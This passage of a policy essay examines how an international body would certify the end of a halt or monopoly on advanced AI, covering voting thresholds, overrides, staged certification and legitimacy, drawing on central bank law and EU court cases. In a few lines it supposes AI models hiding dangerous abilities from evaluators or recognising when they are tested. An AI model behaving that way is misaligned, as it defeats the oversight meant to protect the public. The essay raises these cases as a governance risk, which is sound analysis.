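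Since none of these conditions is ready to use, Finke recommends agreeing on the limits now and on the conditions later. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before agreeing on any emissions cuts. The limits would apply from the first day of a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. The organisation would later determine whether the conditions had been met. The conditions would need the parties' approval, because an organisation acting alone might make them too lax or too strict. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also leave at four months' notice after extraordinary events. Where unanimity seems too unlikely, Finke would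 let a chosen group of parties approve the conditions.

It is sensible for experts to draft the standard, governments to adopt it and experts to apply it. The deadline is the weak point because an extension needs agreement. A state that wants the limits to end can reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Finke's own objection to time limits, that they give interested parties a date to organise around, applies here too.

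### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has the opposite default. It would last indefinitely and stop all work towards superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

Article III creates an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, and a technical body under a director-general. The council sets policy, adopts the budget and acts only by consensus. Any council member can veto any decision of the technical body. The council also appoints the director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall the director-general. The article does not require the council to state grounds or hold a hearing for a recall.

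The technical body can still allow exceptions for activities such as medical technology and order a pause in training when a model behaves worryingly. If delay would be dangerous, the director-general can change the computing thresholds at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Even medium-sized training runs, between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

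Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement is viable without both powers and that a small council can adapt the rules quickly. They also expect the consensus rule to resist short-term pressure to weaken the limits. This design may suit a halt meant mainly to reassure two rivals. But the director-general is an agent rather than a trustee, as easy to dismiss as Bustani was and as dependent on renewal as Chang was.

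The draft is much less definite about how the halt would end. Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions:

- Research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a record of success lasting years.
- Experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist on misuse and proliferation.
- A globally monitored AI project proceeds with due caution.

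Leaders might add other conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment. But the article on revising the treaty assigns nobody to judge whether these conditions have been met. The council could end the halt by amending the treaty, or the technical body could raise the thresholds step by step if no council member used its veto. Other states could make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote. Either the United States or China could therefore prolong the halt indefinitely, whatever the evidence showed. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt may last decades because they consider building superintelligence too early far worse than building it late.

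### How many of nine members must agree

A voting rule that makes wrongful certification rarer also makes wrongful refusal more common, and vice versa. Suppose each of nine members judges the evidence wrongly 20 per cent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. If a system is unsafe, a simple majority wrongly certifies it when at least five members are wrong, which happens about 2 per cent of the time. Now suppose that bribes or threats make two members always vote to certify. Only three of the other seven then need to be wrong, and the chance of wrongful certification rises to 15 per cent.

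| Votes needed to certify | Unsafe case: wrongly certifies | Same, with two members captured | Safe case: wrongly refuses | Same, with two members captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 2% | 15% | 2% | 15% |
| Six | 0.3% | 3% | 9% | 42% |
| Seven | 0.03% | 0.5% | 26% | 79% |

A seven-vote rule almost always prevents premature ending but often causes needless extension. If two captured members always vote against ending, the other seven must all be right. If each has a 0.8 chance of being right, the chance that all seven are is only 0.8⁷, or 21 per cent.

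The best voting rule depends on how much worse a premature ending is than a needless wait. If safe and unsafe cases are equally likely and no member is captured, seven votes give the lowest expected loss when a premature ending is 99 times as bad, but six do better when it is 9 times as bad. A strict rule can also duplicate caution that members already apply. Members who use a 1 per cent risk limit will already refuse in many doubtful cases, and requiring seven of them to agree adds further caution that nobody debated. Resistance to capture is a better reason for a seven-vote rule, since two corrupt votes do far less to produce a certificate under it.

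Annual reviews give the body more chances to certify, whether or not the situation is safe. If members' mistakes are independent from one review to the next, a simple majority would certify an unsafe situation at least once in five reviews with a probability of 9 per cent, or 55 per cent with two captured members. Under the seven-vote rule, the figures are 0.2 and 2.3 per cent. If the situation is safe, the probability that the seven-vote rule would still produce a refusal at each of the first three reviews is 2 per cent with honest members and 49 per cent with two captured members.

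These numbers understate the risk of wrongly certifying an unsafe model, because the members would read the same files and rely on the same tests. Suppose that in one unsafe case out of ten, the consortium's models hide a dangerous ability so well that everyone misses it. In the remaining cases, each member errs independently 11 per cent of the time, so each is still wrong 20 per cent of the time overall. The body then wrongly certifies in about 10 per cent of unsafe cases, whether the rule requires five votes or all nine. For the seven-vote rule, that is more than 300 times the original figure. If a false alarm likewise misleads everyone in one safe case out of ten, the seven-vote rule wrongly refuses certification in 16 per cent of safe cases instead of 26, because members with shared errors disagree less often.

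A voting rule cannot correct a mistake that every member makes, so the body has to make shared mistakes less likely. It could have separate teams use different methods, without seeing each other's results until all have reported. It could also ask members to write down their own estimates before discussing the case, and assign one team to argue that the tests missed something. Appointing members from several fields also helps, as long as they don't all defer to the same few AI specialists.

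### What happens after a deadlock

Under a seven-vote rule, five or six members may vote to certify and still fall short. If members are honest and err independently, this happens in about 24 per cent of safe cases and 2 per cent of unsafe ones. If safe and unsafe cases are equally likely beforehand, a vote of five or six in favour therefore means the situation is about 93 per cent likely to be safe. The remaining risk of about 7 per cent would be acceptable for most decisions, but it is too high where governments will accept only 1 per cent.

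The treaty has to specify what happens when a vote falls short. If exclusivity continues by default, three members can prolong it, and a state that profits from the monopoly needs only to keep the body divided. If exclusivity lapses unless the body votes to extend it, the default favours those who want it to end. If an extension needs seven votes, the figures in the table are reversed, and exclusivity would end prematurely in 26 per cent of unsafe cases, or 79 per cent with two captured members. The choice of default can therefore matter more than the number of votes required. The same difference arises between governments. Under Finke's plan, a state that refuses to agree helps to end the limits, while under the MIRI draft it keeps them in place.

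Continuing is the safer default for the final step, which nobody can reverse. But a deadlock should not unconditionally give those who benefit from it an extra year. The rules could require the body to vote again after six months, and require the refusing members to name the evidence that would change their minds. After a third deadlock, a small, reversible relaxation could begin automatically unless five members voted that it was unsafe. If the relaxation were unsafe, two captured members would defeat that safeguard about 15 per cent of the time, which may be tolerable for a step that the body can undo.

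### Overrides in central bank laws

Some central bank laws let the government overrule the bank if it does so openly. Section 12 of the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989* let the government direct the bank to pursue a different economic objective. The Canadian and British governments have similar powers.

| | New Zealand, 1989 Act | Canada | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The cabinet, by formal order | The finance minister, with the cabinet's approval | The Treasury, by formal order |
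| When | At any time | After consulting the governor about a disagreement | In extreme economic circumstances, if the public interest requires it |
| Publicity | A published order | A written directive, published and sent to parliament | An order laid before parliament |
| How long it lasts | Up to 12 months, renewable | A period stated in the directive | 28 days unless both houses approve, and three months at most |

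None of these governments is known to have used its power. Canada's power grew out of the Coyne affair. James Coyne, the Bank of Canada's governor, kept credit tight while unemployment was high, and ministers complained that they could not control him. In 1961 the government asked him to resign and introduced a bill to declare his post vacant. The Senate rejected the bill, and Coyne then resigned. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the post on the understanding that the government could direct the bank in a serious disagreement, but would have to do so openly. Parliament wrote this into law in 1967. Since then, a minister who dislikes the bank's policy but issues no directive has shared responsibility for it.

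An override can change a central bank's behaviour even if no one uses it. Debelle and Fischer summarise a model by Susanne Lohmann (1992) in which the government can overrule a conservative central banker but incurs a loss by doing so. In the earlier inflation example, the public wanted inflation of 10 when war broke out and the banker stopped at 2.5, which gave the public a loss of about 28 by its own preferences (½ × 7.5²). Suppose the delay and embarrassment of an override amount to a loss of 8 for the government. It will then overrule the banker if the public's loss exceeds 8, which happens when inflation is below 6 (½ × 4² = 8). The banker therefore sets inflation at 6 and keeps control. In a normal year, the public's loss from the banker's restraint is only about 1, so the government does nothing and the banker can keep inflation at 0.5.

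The clean record is therefore hard to interpret. Governments may have respected their central banks, or the banks may have given way just enough to avoid a directive. Ministers may also have telephoned privately instead, which leaves no published order. An override works as intended only if it is the sole lawful way to instruct the body, so the treaty should ban private instructions and require the body to publish a log of its contacts with governments.

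### An override for the certifying body

Governments should be able to suspend a certificate, but not to issue one themselves. If they could certify over the body's refusal, they could end exclusivity prematurely whenever enough of them wanted to. Governments that think the body is too cautious could raise the acceptable level of risk at the five-year review. In an emergency, such as the discovery that a state outside the treaty has nearly caught up, they could ask the body for a new verdict within 30 days.

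The 180 days between a certificate and the end of exclusivity would give governments time to act. An override could require votes from two-thirds of the consortium's members and two-thirds of the states that had given up their own programmes. Each government would publish its vote and its reasons. The override would last 12 months, as in New Zealand, and governments could renew it only once.

An override should also be expensive. In the earlier example, the most influential government preferred its 15 a year from the monopoly to the net benefit of 6 from ending it. If an override meant giving up all the monopoly's profits for that year, the government would get nothing by overriding the certificate and 6 by letting it stand, so it would not override. But if new evidence raised the expected loss from 4 to 30, ending exclusivity would leave the government 20 worse off (10 − 30), and it would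 override the certificate even at that price. The forfeited money could pay for outside safety research, but it should not go to states that vote on the override, since they would then have a reason to support one.

An override could influence a certifying body even if governments never use it, and this is more worrying than at a central bank. In Lohmann's model, the government wants what the public wants, so a banker who anticipates an override usually makes a better decision. But a member of the certifying body who anticipates one may withhold a justified certificate to keep the body from being publicly overruled. Making the override hard to use reduces this risk, but the body should still publish its finding before governments reveal how they would vote.

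### Certifying in stages

Finke imagines raising the computing limit in stages, which reduces the harm that one wrong verdict can do. Suppose that wrongly ending exclusivity all at once would be 99 times as bad as waiting needlessly. Ending it is then justified only if the chance of error is below 1 per cent. Suppose also that the first stage brings a tenth of the benefit of a full ending but risks only a hundredth of the loss, because the body can still reverse it. The loss is then only 9.9 times the benefit, and the threshold rises to about 9 per cent.

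To keep the early stages reversible, the treaty could let a licensed developer train larger models in inspected data centres but not release the weights or move them elsewhere. The body would need the power to stop training, like the one in the MIRI draft. It could also borrow that draft's 30-day rule, so that the chair could suspend a stage at once but the suspension would end after 30 days unless five members voted to keep it. Suspending a stage should take fewer votes than opening one, but no single official should be able to restore the monopoly for long.

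If stages were defined only by computing power, each stage would allow more capable models over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, about two years of better algorithms have the same effect as a tenfold increase in the limit, even if the body approves nothing. To keep the permitted level of ability constant, the body would have to lower the limit each year or define each stage by what the models can do. Developers cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so adjusting a computing limit every year is probably more practical.

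Every stage also gives opponents another chance to block progress. With four stages, seven votes required for each and annual reviews, honest members would take an average of 5.4 years to approve all four, even if the situation were safe throughout. If two captured members always refused, the average would be 19 years. Requiring only five votes for the first three stages would reduce that to about eight years. It would also make the body more likely to open an early stage wrongly, so a five-vote rule makes sense only where the body can close the stage again.

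Closing a stage may be politically difficult even when it is technically easy. A developer that has spent billions on a data centre will fight a suspension, and its government will probably help. The licence should therefore state in advance which findings would trigger a suspension, and rule out compensation. Developers would invest less at first. That would delay the benefits, but fewer people would have a reason to resist a suspension.

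Success at one stage is limited evidence about the next, because a larger model may have abilities that smaller ones lacked, including the ability to recognise when it is being tested. If the models at one stage did not behave as the body had publicly predicted, the next stage should wait, even if nothing had gone wrong. The last stage, in which developers could release weights and work without inspection, can't be undone, so it should require seven votes and the full 180 days.

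## Legitimacy costs and ways of holding the body to account

Every safeguard that keeps governments from steering the certifying body also keeps voters from steering it. Suppose the body refuses a certificate for the tenth year in a row, and a voter in Brazil believes people are dying because the delay keeps outsiders from using the consortium's technology to look for medicines. She can vote out her president, but no president can dismiss the members or tell them what to decide. If the last step needs seven of nine votes, three members can keep the monopoly in place. Most of the eight billion people affected had no part in choosing those three and may never see the evidence they relied on.

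The objection grows stronger with time. Voters may be glad that the body resists a passing mood, but after twenty years it could be resisting the settled view of most people. Elections also help to correct officials who share a blind spot, as nine experts from a handful of universities and laboratories might well do. The objection holds even if the members judge wisely, because a good king may also judge wisely and still lack democratic legitimacy.

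The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf argues in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998) that legitimating arguments must establish a moral duty to comply with binding decisions even when those decisions conflict with a person's own preferences. In *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity* (2012), he adds that the need for such arguments rises with the sacrifice a decision imposes and with how much people care about it. Few people feel strongly about a quarter-point rise in interest rates, but a ruling that keeps a whole country out of advanced AI for another year needs far more support. A certifying body as legitimate as a central bank might therefore still not be legitimate enough.

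### Consent, results and fair procedure

Scharpf separates two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from government *by* the people, meaning that decisions express what they want. Output legitimacy comes from government *for* the people, meaning that decisions solve common problems and don't serve the office-holders or their friends. Vivien Schmidt, an American scholar of European politics, added a third source, throughput, which is the quality of the process that turns demands into decisions, including how open and accountable it is.

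The certifying body's input legitimacy would come from the treaty. Scharpf thought the ECB's independence had this kind of support, because national governments and parliaments had granted it in explicit and hotly debated decisions. Parliaments could do the same for a certifying body. But the ban would also apply to states that never signed the treaty, and for them it would be something others had imposed.

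A world vote wouldn't fill the gap. Scharpf argues that a minority accepts being outvoted only if it feels part of the same people as the majority. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who imagines Germany absorbing Denmark and promising the Danes full representation in the German parliament. The Danes would still object, because they don't see themselves as part of a German electorate. Scharpf saw no such common people even in the European Union, although its institutions had come closer to those of a national democracy than any other international organisation's.

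Consent through a treaty is also weaker than it appears, and Scharpf uses a small model to explain why. Three countries want a joint solution to a problem, and their voters prefer solutions at 1, 3 and 5 on a scale where 0 means no agreement. The scale could stand for the strictness of a joint AI regime. Each country's loss is the distance between the outcome and its voters' preference.

| Outcome | Country A (wants 1) | Country B (wants 3) | Country C (wants 5) | Total loss |
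|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Agreement on 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Agreement on 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Agreement on 3, with B and C each paying A 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The last row is the best bargain because it has the lowest total loss and leaves every country better off than no agreement would. But to reach it, A's negotiators have to accept a regime much stricter than their voters asked for. They also have to learn the other countries' real limits, which they can do only in confidence, so they can't fully explain the deal at home. Parliament then has to accept or reject the deal without changing it. Scharpf considers this gap between negotiators and voters the most serious threat to democratic legitimacy in international bargaining. Governments could narrow it by publishing the proposed risk standard before they sign and giving parliaments a separate vote on it,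 since the standard depends on values more than the rest of the treaty does.

The body would struggle to earn output legitimacy, meaning legitimacy based on good results, because outsiders can seldom tell a justified refusal from a needless one. For its first ten years, its only evidence of good results would be sound forecasts and smaller rulings that turned out well.

Procedure, the remaining source of legitimacy, can do less than its supporters hope. In the working paper *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010), Schmidt suggested that better procedure, participation and results could reinforce one another. In the more cautious published version (2013), Schmidt argues that good procedure rarely persuades the public to forgive bad results or a lack of participation, whereas corrupt, biased or incompetent procedure discredits both. In *Is there a deficit of throughput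 legitimacy in the EU?* (2019), Schmidt still holds that good procedure is indispensable but cannot replace participation or results. Good procedure at the certifying body would not reconcile the Brazilian voter to a tenth refusal, but news that its chair had taken a private call from a minister the night before a vote could discredit a correct verdict.

### Critics and defenders of unelected power

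Some critics doubt that independent central banks ever solved a real problem. In *Rational Fictions*, Kathleen McNamara (2002) argues that the usual case for them rests on contestable claims about democracy and economic results, and that the evidence casts doubt on how bad the supposed inflation problem was. Her sociological explanation is that governments copy organisations that other governments already regard as proper, which would make independence partly a social convention.

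Later evidence goes against the strongest version of McNamara's argument, since Jung and colleagues found that reforms reduced money growth, at least in democracies and before 2001. Governments can also copy something because it works. Her account is still a useful warning, because nearly every feature of the certifying body described so far is borrowed from another institution. Governments might create such a body because doing so looked responsible, and people could trust it only because it resembled a respected central bank.

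Other critics accept that central bank independence works but question whom it benefits. Thomas Palley (2019), in *Central Bank Independence*, contends that it entrenches neoliberal interests, and Rochon and Vallet (2022), in *The institutions of the people, by the people and for the people*, stress that monetary policy always has winners and losers. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, who has made the best-known case of this kind, concedes in *Central bank technocrats rule democratic roost* that central banks control inflation better when they concentrate on it, but points out that low inflation is only a means to growth and jobs. His lecture *Central Banking in a Democratic Society* (1998) calls for central banks that are accountable and sensitive to democratic processes. A similar newspaper column, Açık Radyo's *Too important for bankers*, grants that technocrats could choose the software for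 clearing payments but argues that decisions that trade unemployment against inflation belong in politics.

Defenders usually reply that politicians can make the trade-off in advance and leave only the technical part to experts. Philosophers of science debated a similar claim in the 1950s. Richard Rudner argued that scientists make a value judgement whenever they accept a hypothesis, because how much evidence they need depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all, and can instead report probabilities and let others decide how to act on them. The certifying body follows Jeffrey's plan, since governments set the acceptable risk and members estimate the actual risk. But Rudner had anticipated this answer, and observed that settling on a probability also means judging that the evidence for it is good enough. Evidence about advanced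 AI is so thin that two honest members could look at the same material and estimate the risk at 0.5 and 5 per cent, and their attitudes to risk might explain part of the difference. Stiglitz's objection is therefore much weaker when applied to the body, but it still has some force.

Giandomenico Majone and Andrew Moravcsik defend the European Union mainly on its results. Pinelli (2020) recounts that Majone and Scharpf, among others, argued that the EU's core functions don't need input legitimacy of their own. Majone reasoned that unelected agencies may pursue policies from which everyone can gain, but that redistribution needs a majority's approval. Moravcsik pointed to the many vetoes that restrain the EU, and added that national democracies also give tasks such as central banking and constitutional judgment to unelected officials. Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix replied in 2006 that even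 a restrained and competent institution may drift away from what voters want. They argued that voters work out what they want partly by watching rival leaders debate, and that the EU gave them few such debates.

Neither defence applies easily here. Ending exclusivity would redistribute an enormous amount of power, so Majone's argument covers the safety finding only if governments have already settled who gains and who loses. The vetoes in Moravcsik's argument protect people when inaction means they are left alone, but under exclusivity inaction keeps a worldwide ban in force, so each additional veto makes the ban harder to lift.

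Certification only partly meets Tucker's tests for delegation, but Tucker's case for central bank independence offers a better argument for the body. A government that controls the money supply can raise revenue through inflation without asking parliament, so Tucker sees an independent central bank as a way of maintaining the separation of powers. The bank works within a mandate that the legislature wrote and can rewrite or cancel. Presidents and prime ministers who control a monopoly on advanced AI pose a similar problem. If they also decide when the monopoly ends, they can keep enormous power without any new vote. A certifying body would mainly take that decision away from executives, who might abuse it, since voters never really had it.

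The weak point in holding a treaty-based certifying body to account is that no single legislature can rewrite its mandate. The British parliament can change the Bank of England's objectives next year, but it can only withdraw Britain from a treaty. Van 't Klooster, in *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy*, defends delegating even political choices to unelected experts, provided that this serves the government's ultimate policy aims. That condition is hard to apply when forty governments have different aims.

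Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane wrote about institutions of this type in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They thought global democracy was out of reach and proposed a standard that real institutions could meet. Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution. It must not violate basic human rights, it must do better than the feasible alternatives, and its conduct must match its declared goals. It must also release enough information for outsiders to check whether it meets these conditions and to dispute its goals.

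The certifying body does best on the comparison with feasible alternatives. Without the body, the decision would probably fall to a few heads of government, or to two under the MIRI draft, and voters in most countries can't dismiss those leaders either. The body does worst on information, because it keeps secrets. Consent is also difficult. Buchanan and Keohane give special weight to democracies because a dictator's signature is little evidence of what the people under him want, but a consortium without China would hardly be worth having.

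An advisory panel could avoid most of these objections, because advice doesn't require anyone's consent. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) calls for an expert body that would stay out of regulation and policymaking. But governments could ignore such a panel whenever that suited them, and states that had given up their own programmes would have no assurance that exclusivity would ever end.

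### The German ruling on ECB bond purchases

People who believe that an insulated body has exceeded its mandate can challenge it in court, as happened to the European Central Bank (ECB). In March 2015 the ECB began buying government bonds to bring inflation up to just below 2 per cent, and by November 2019 it had bought about €2.1 trillion worth. A group of Germans complained that this went beyond monetary policy. The EU Court of Justice rejected that view in 2018, but Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted part of it on 5 May 2020, by seven votes to one, according to Freshfields' *The ECB's bond purchase programme in the crosshairs* (2020).

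In *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), the German Federal Constitutional Court objected that the ECB had never shown that it had weighed the programme's side effects, such as losses for savers, cheaper borrowing for governments and the survival of companies that should have failed. Without a record of that weighing, no court could check whether the bank had kept to its mandate. The judges did not find that the programme did more harm than good, or that it unlawfully financed governments. The EU court had asked only whether the ECB had made a "manifest" error. The German judges held that such a lenient test would let the bank gradually expand its own powers, and that the EU court's judgment did not bind them on this point.

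Germany's constitutional court couldn't give the ECB orders, so it gave them to German institutions. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to leave the ECB's bond-buying programme after three months unless the ECB showed that the side effects were not disproportionate. The German government and parliament had to press the ECB to show this. The legal basis was the right to vote, which loses some of its value when an international body takes on powers that the elected parliament never gave it.

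Within three days of the judgment, the EU court restated that only it could rule on whether an EU institution had broken EU law, and the president of the European Commission insisted that the court had the final word, as European Sources Online's *BVerfG Judgment regarding ECB's Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP)* records. The ECB (2020) took note of the judgment and said it was fully committed to its mandate. The dispute then ended quietly. The ECB let the Bundesbank pass documents, some of them confidential, to the German government and parliament, and in July the parliament voted that the documents were sufficient. In 2021 the Constitutional Court refused to take enforcement further, and the Commission opened a case against Germany, which it later closed.

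The German judges themselves described the problem they had created. EU law would soon differ from country to country if every national court could freely overrule EU bodies, but if none could, those bodies could amend the treaties just by interpreting them. Luiss' *The Decision of the German Constitutional Court* (2022) notes that the German court had claimed the power to overrule EU bodies in several earlier cases and that other supreme courts exercise a similar control.

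A certifying body could provoke the same kind of case by following its mandate, which would require it to judge danger and ignore the economic cost of waiting. The German judges condemned the ECB for pursuing its goal "unconditionally" while ignoring economic effects. A court in a country with high unemployment could ask whether anyone had weighed the tenth year of exclusivity against the growth it prevented. The treaty should therefore require governments to do that weighing at the five-yearly review of the acceptable risk, and to publish it. The German court also demanded fuller justification the longer the bond purchases went on. The same rule would suit exclusivity, so that a tenth refusal would need a more thorough explanation than a second.

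### The Statement on Superintelligence and public buy-in

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group and think tank, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Lifting the ban would require "strong public buy-in" as well as a "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and keep the technology under control. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists some of the statement's unusually varied supporters. The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures by the end of the first day.

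A certifying body could help assess whether there is broad scientific consensus, though it would need a definition of "broad". People might oppose even a perfectly safe system because they fear for their jobs or dislike the idea of machines that outthink them, so public buy-in is not a technical matter. Experts on AI testing have no special knowledge of whether the public agrees, and no right to agree on its behalf. This condition is easily left out. Scher and colleagues present the MIRI treaty draft as an illustration of how the statement's prohibition could look in practice, but none of their four suggested conditions for ending the halt concerns public support.

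Polls are an obvious but poor measure of what the public wants. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), includes a poll of Americans in which 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation, and 5 per cent supported the unregulated status quo. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summed this up as 95 per cent of Americans not wanting a race to superintelligence, but that 95 per cent may include people who want a race with rules or have no opinion. An organisation that favoured development could probably get the opposite result by commissioning different questions. The poll also excludes the roughly 96 per cent of the world's people who live outside the United States.

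Referendums would give a clearer answer, but someone would still have to decide how much support counts as "strong". In 2005, nearly 58 per cent of voters in the Canadian province of British Columbia supported a new electoral system recommended by a citizens' assembly, but it failed because the government had set the threshold at 60 per cent. The threshold matters even more for a worldwide decision. If forty member states each had to show majority support, and each had an independent 95 per cent chance of doing so, all forty would succeed only about 13 per cent of the time (0.95⁴⁰), so requiring every public to agree would make exclusivity very hard to end.

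The certifying body should have no role in certifying public buy-in. Each state could decide by its own constitutional procedure, through a referendum or a vote in parliament. The treaty could require approval from states that contain, say, 60 per cent of the member states' combined population and include most of those that gave up their programmes. In a dictatorship, that procedure would reveal little about public opinion, and no treaty wording can fix this. The vote should come after the safety finding. If it came before, the body's members would know which finding the public wanted, and if the two happened together, each campaign would treat the body's evidence as campaign material.

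The statement also requires strong public support for lifting the ban but not for imposing it, an imbalance its supporters rarely discuss. That may be right if superintelligence is as dangerous as the signatories believe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, describes the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. But if the bar for public support were 60 per cent, a government that wanted exclusivity to last could use the buy-in condition to keep it for as long as 41 per cent of people remained nervous. The treaty should therefore also require a fresh vote on keeping exclusivity if the body has certified but the public has refused for several years.

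### Reasons, hearings and audits

The easiest way for the body to account for its decisions is to explain them. Published reasons let outsiders see whether it applied the standard that governments set, but only if they are readable. Schmidt writes in a working paper that the EU's efforts at openness often overwhelm anyone who tries to sort through the documents. A ten-page statement of the findings that decided the vote would serve the public better than ten thousand pages of test results, which could be given to specialists separately.

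Dissents show that the losing argument received serious attention. When an international team of scientists produced an interim report on AI safety for the British government in 2024, Ireland's representative on its advisory panel added a short note calling the tone too negative. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) mention the note in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. They believe that scientific rigour alone won't win such reports political acceptance and that governments need some part in the drafting. At the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, representatives of 195 governments approve the summary line by line. This commits them to the findings, but a full report takes five to seven years, and critics have accused the panel of softening its predictions to get agreement. Members of the certifying body should write their own reasons, and governments could publish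 replies beside them.

Signed dissents would expose members to the retaliation that the ICC's judges have suffered. Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argued in *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017) that an international court can combine at most two of three things: independence, judges who must seek reappointment, and public disclosure of how each judge voted. Members with single terms could in theory vote openly, since nobody can refuse to reappoint them. But they could still be sanctioned or prosecuted, so dissents should be as anonymous as the votes, with the arguments still visible to outsiders.

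Secrecy limits published reasons more than it limits any other instrument, because a full account of why a model is dangerous might teach someone to misuse it. The body could put such details in a sealed annex and, on the day of the verdict, publish the annex's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if even one letter of the file changes. Once the details were harmless, the body could release the annex, and anyone could check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten it. The hash can't show that the body wrote the annex honestly.

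Schmidt stresses that accountability needs a forum where someone asks questions, as well as openness. The ECB's president answers questions from a committee of the European Parliament four times a year, and the chair of the Federal Reserve testifies to Congress twice a year. A certifying body could appear before a conference of national legislators, including some from states outside the consortium. Patients' groups, trade unions and small countries could also speak there, perhaps with help towards their costs. The European Commission has similarly supported women's and consumers' groups at the EU level, to balance business lobbies that were already well organised.

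Hearings also give politicians a legal way to pressure the body. A senator who asks "Can you assure us that there will be no certificate before the election?" is applying the same pressure in public as he could in a private telephone call. It would help to let legislators ask about past decisions and methods but not about a pending verdict, and to bar hearings in the two months before a vote. For secret evidence, a few legislators with security clearance could meet in private, as parliamentary intelligence committees do. They could ask informed questions, but couldn't tell their voters what they had learned. In Britain, the prime minister can remove sensitive passages from the intelligence committee's reports. The certifying body should leave such redactions to judges, because the executive may have its own reasons to hide a finding.

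An outside audit goes deeper than a hearing because the auditors examine the files, but it is hard to keep them from re-judging the body's decisions. Since 1978, American law has allowed the Government Accountability Office, which audits public bodies for Congress, to examine the Federal Reserve, but not the Fed's deliberations on monetary policy. Critics in Congress have repeatedly tried to end this exclusion. Their opponents fear that legislators would use audits to punish interest-rate decisions they disliked.

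Auditors could check the certifying body's spending, conflicts of interest and forecasting accuracy every year. They could also give a separate team the evidence from an old case, without the verdict, and see whether it reached a similar estimate of the risk. The body would have to explain any large difference, though a difference wouldn't prove it wrong. These exercises should follow a fixed timetable, since otherwise a government could demand one just before a vote. Qualified auditors are scarce because secrecy means they need security clearance, as well as technical skill and independence from both the consortium and the body.

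### Courts, citizens' assemblies and renewal

The German case suggests that someone will review the body's conduct whether or not the treaty provides for it. A single treaty court would be better than forty national ones. The court should ask whether the body kept to its mandate, considered the main evidence on both sides and gave reasons that a careful reader can follow. If the body failed any of these tests, the court would send the case back without issuing its own verdict, because judges know less about AI than the body's members do.

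National courts will defer to a treaty court only if it provides meaningful review. The United Nations faced this problem in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets governments froze in 2001 after the Security Council put him on a list of people linked to al-Qaeda. He could not see the evidence or answer it. In 2008 the EU Court of Justice struck down the European measure that applied the listing to him, and the following year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to examine such complaints. The court had no authority over the Security Council, just as the German judges had none over the ECB, but in both cases a court's refusal to cooperate led to better procedures at the international level.

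A state that profits from exclusivity could also challenge every certificate as a delaying tactic, so the court should have to rule within 60 days, well inside the 180 days between a certificate and the end of exclusivity. Judges would need to see secret evidence in full. Security-cleared lawyers could contest it on behalf of governments that aren't allowed to see it, although a lawyer who can't discuss the evidence with the client will miss some errors the client would have noticed.

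Citizens' assemblies add the judgement of ordinary people, which experts, auditors and judges lack. A lottery selects the members, who hear from specialists, discuss the question for some weeks and then vote. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended liberalising the country's abortion law in 2017, and about two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. An assembly could advise governments on how much extra risk of catastrophe would be acceptable in return for cheaper medicine or faster growth, though it should not estimate whether a model is hiding an ability. The question of acceptable risk requires hardly any secret information, so secrecy would limit an assembly less than it limits the other instruments.

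A worldwide assembly would struggle to look representative. If a lottery drew 100 people from the whole world, a country with 1 per cent of the world's population would have a 37 per cent chance of getting no seat (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 1,000 people the problem nearly disappears for countries of that size, but a discussion among 1,000 people in dozens of languages is hard to run. Separate national assemblies that answered the same question might work better. Whoever chose the speakers and wrote the briefing papers would have great influence over the assemblies, and the consortium would want to help with both. Participants could also face threats at home, especially in countries where disagreeing with the government is dangerous. The assemblies' conclusions should therefore guide the governments that set the acceptable risk, but not bind them.

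Periodic renewal keeps the body's mandate from resting only on the consent of an earlier electorate. If people vote for about 60 years, then 20 years after a country signs the treaty, roughly a third of its electorate will have been too young to vote at the time of signing. The United States gave its early central banks 20-year charters. Congress let the First Bank of the United States' charter expire in 1811, when renewal failed by one vote in each house, and President Andrew Jackson ended the Second Bank by vetoing its renewal. The Federal Reserve's regional banks also started with 20-year charters in 1914, but Congress made these permanent in 1927, seven years before they would have expired.

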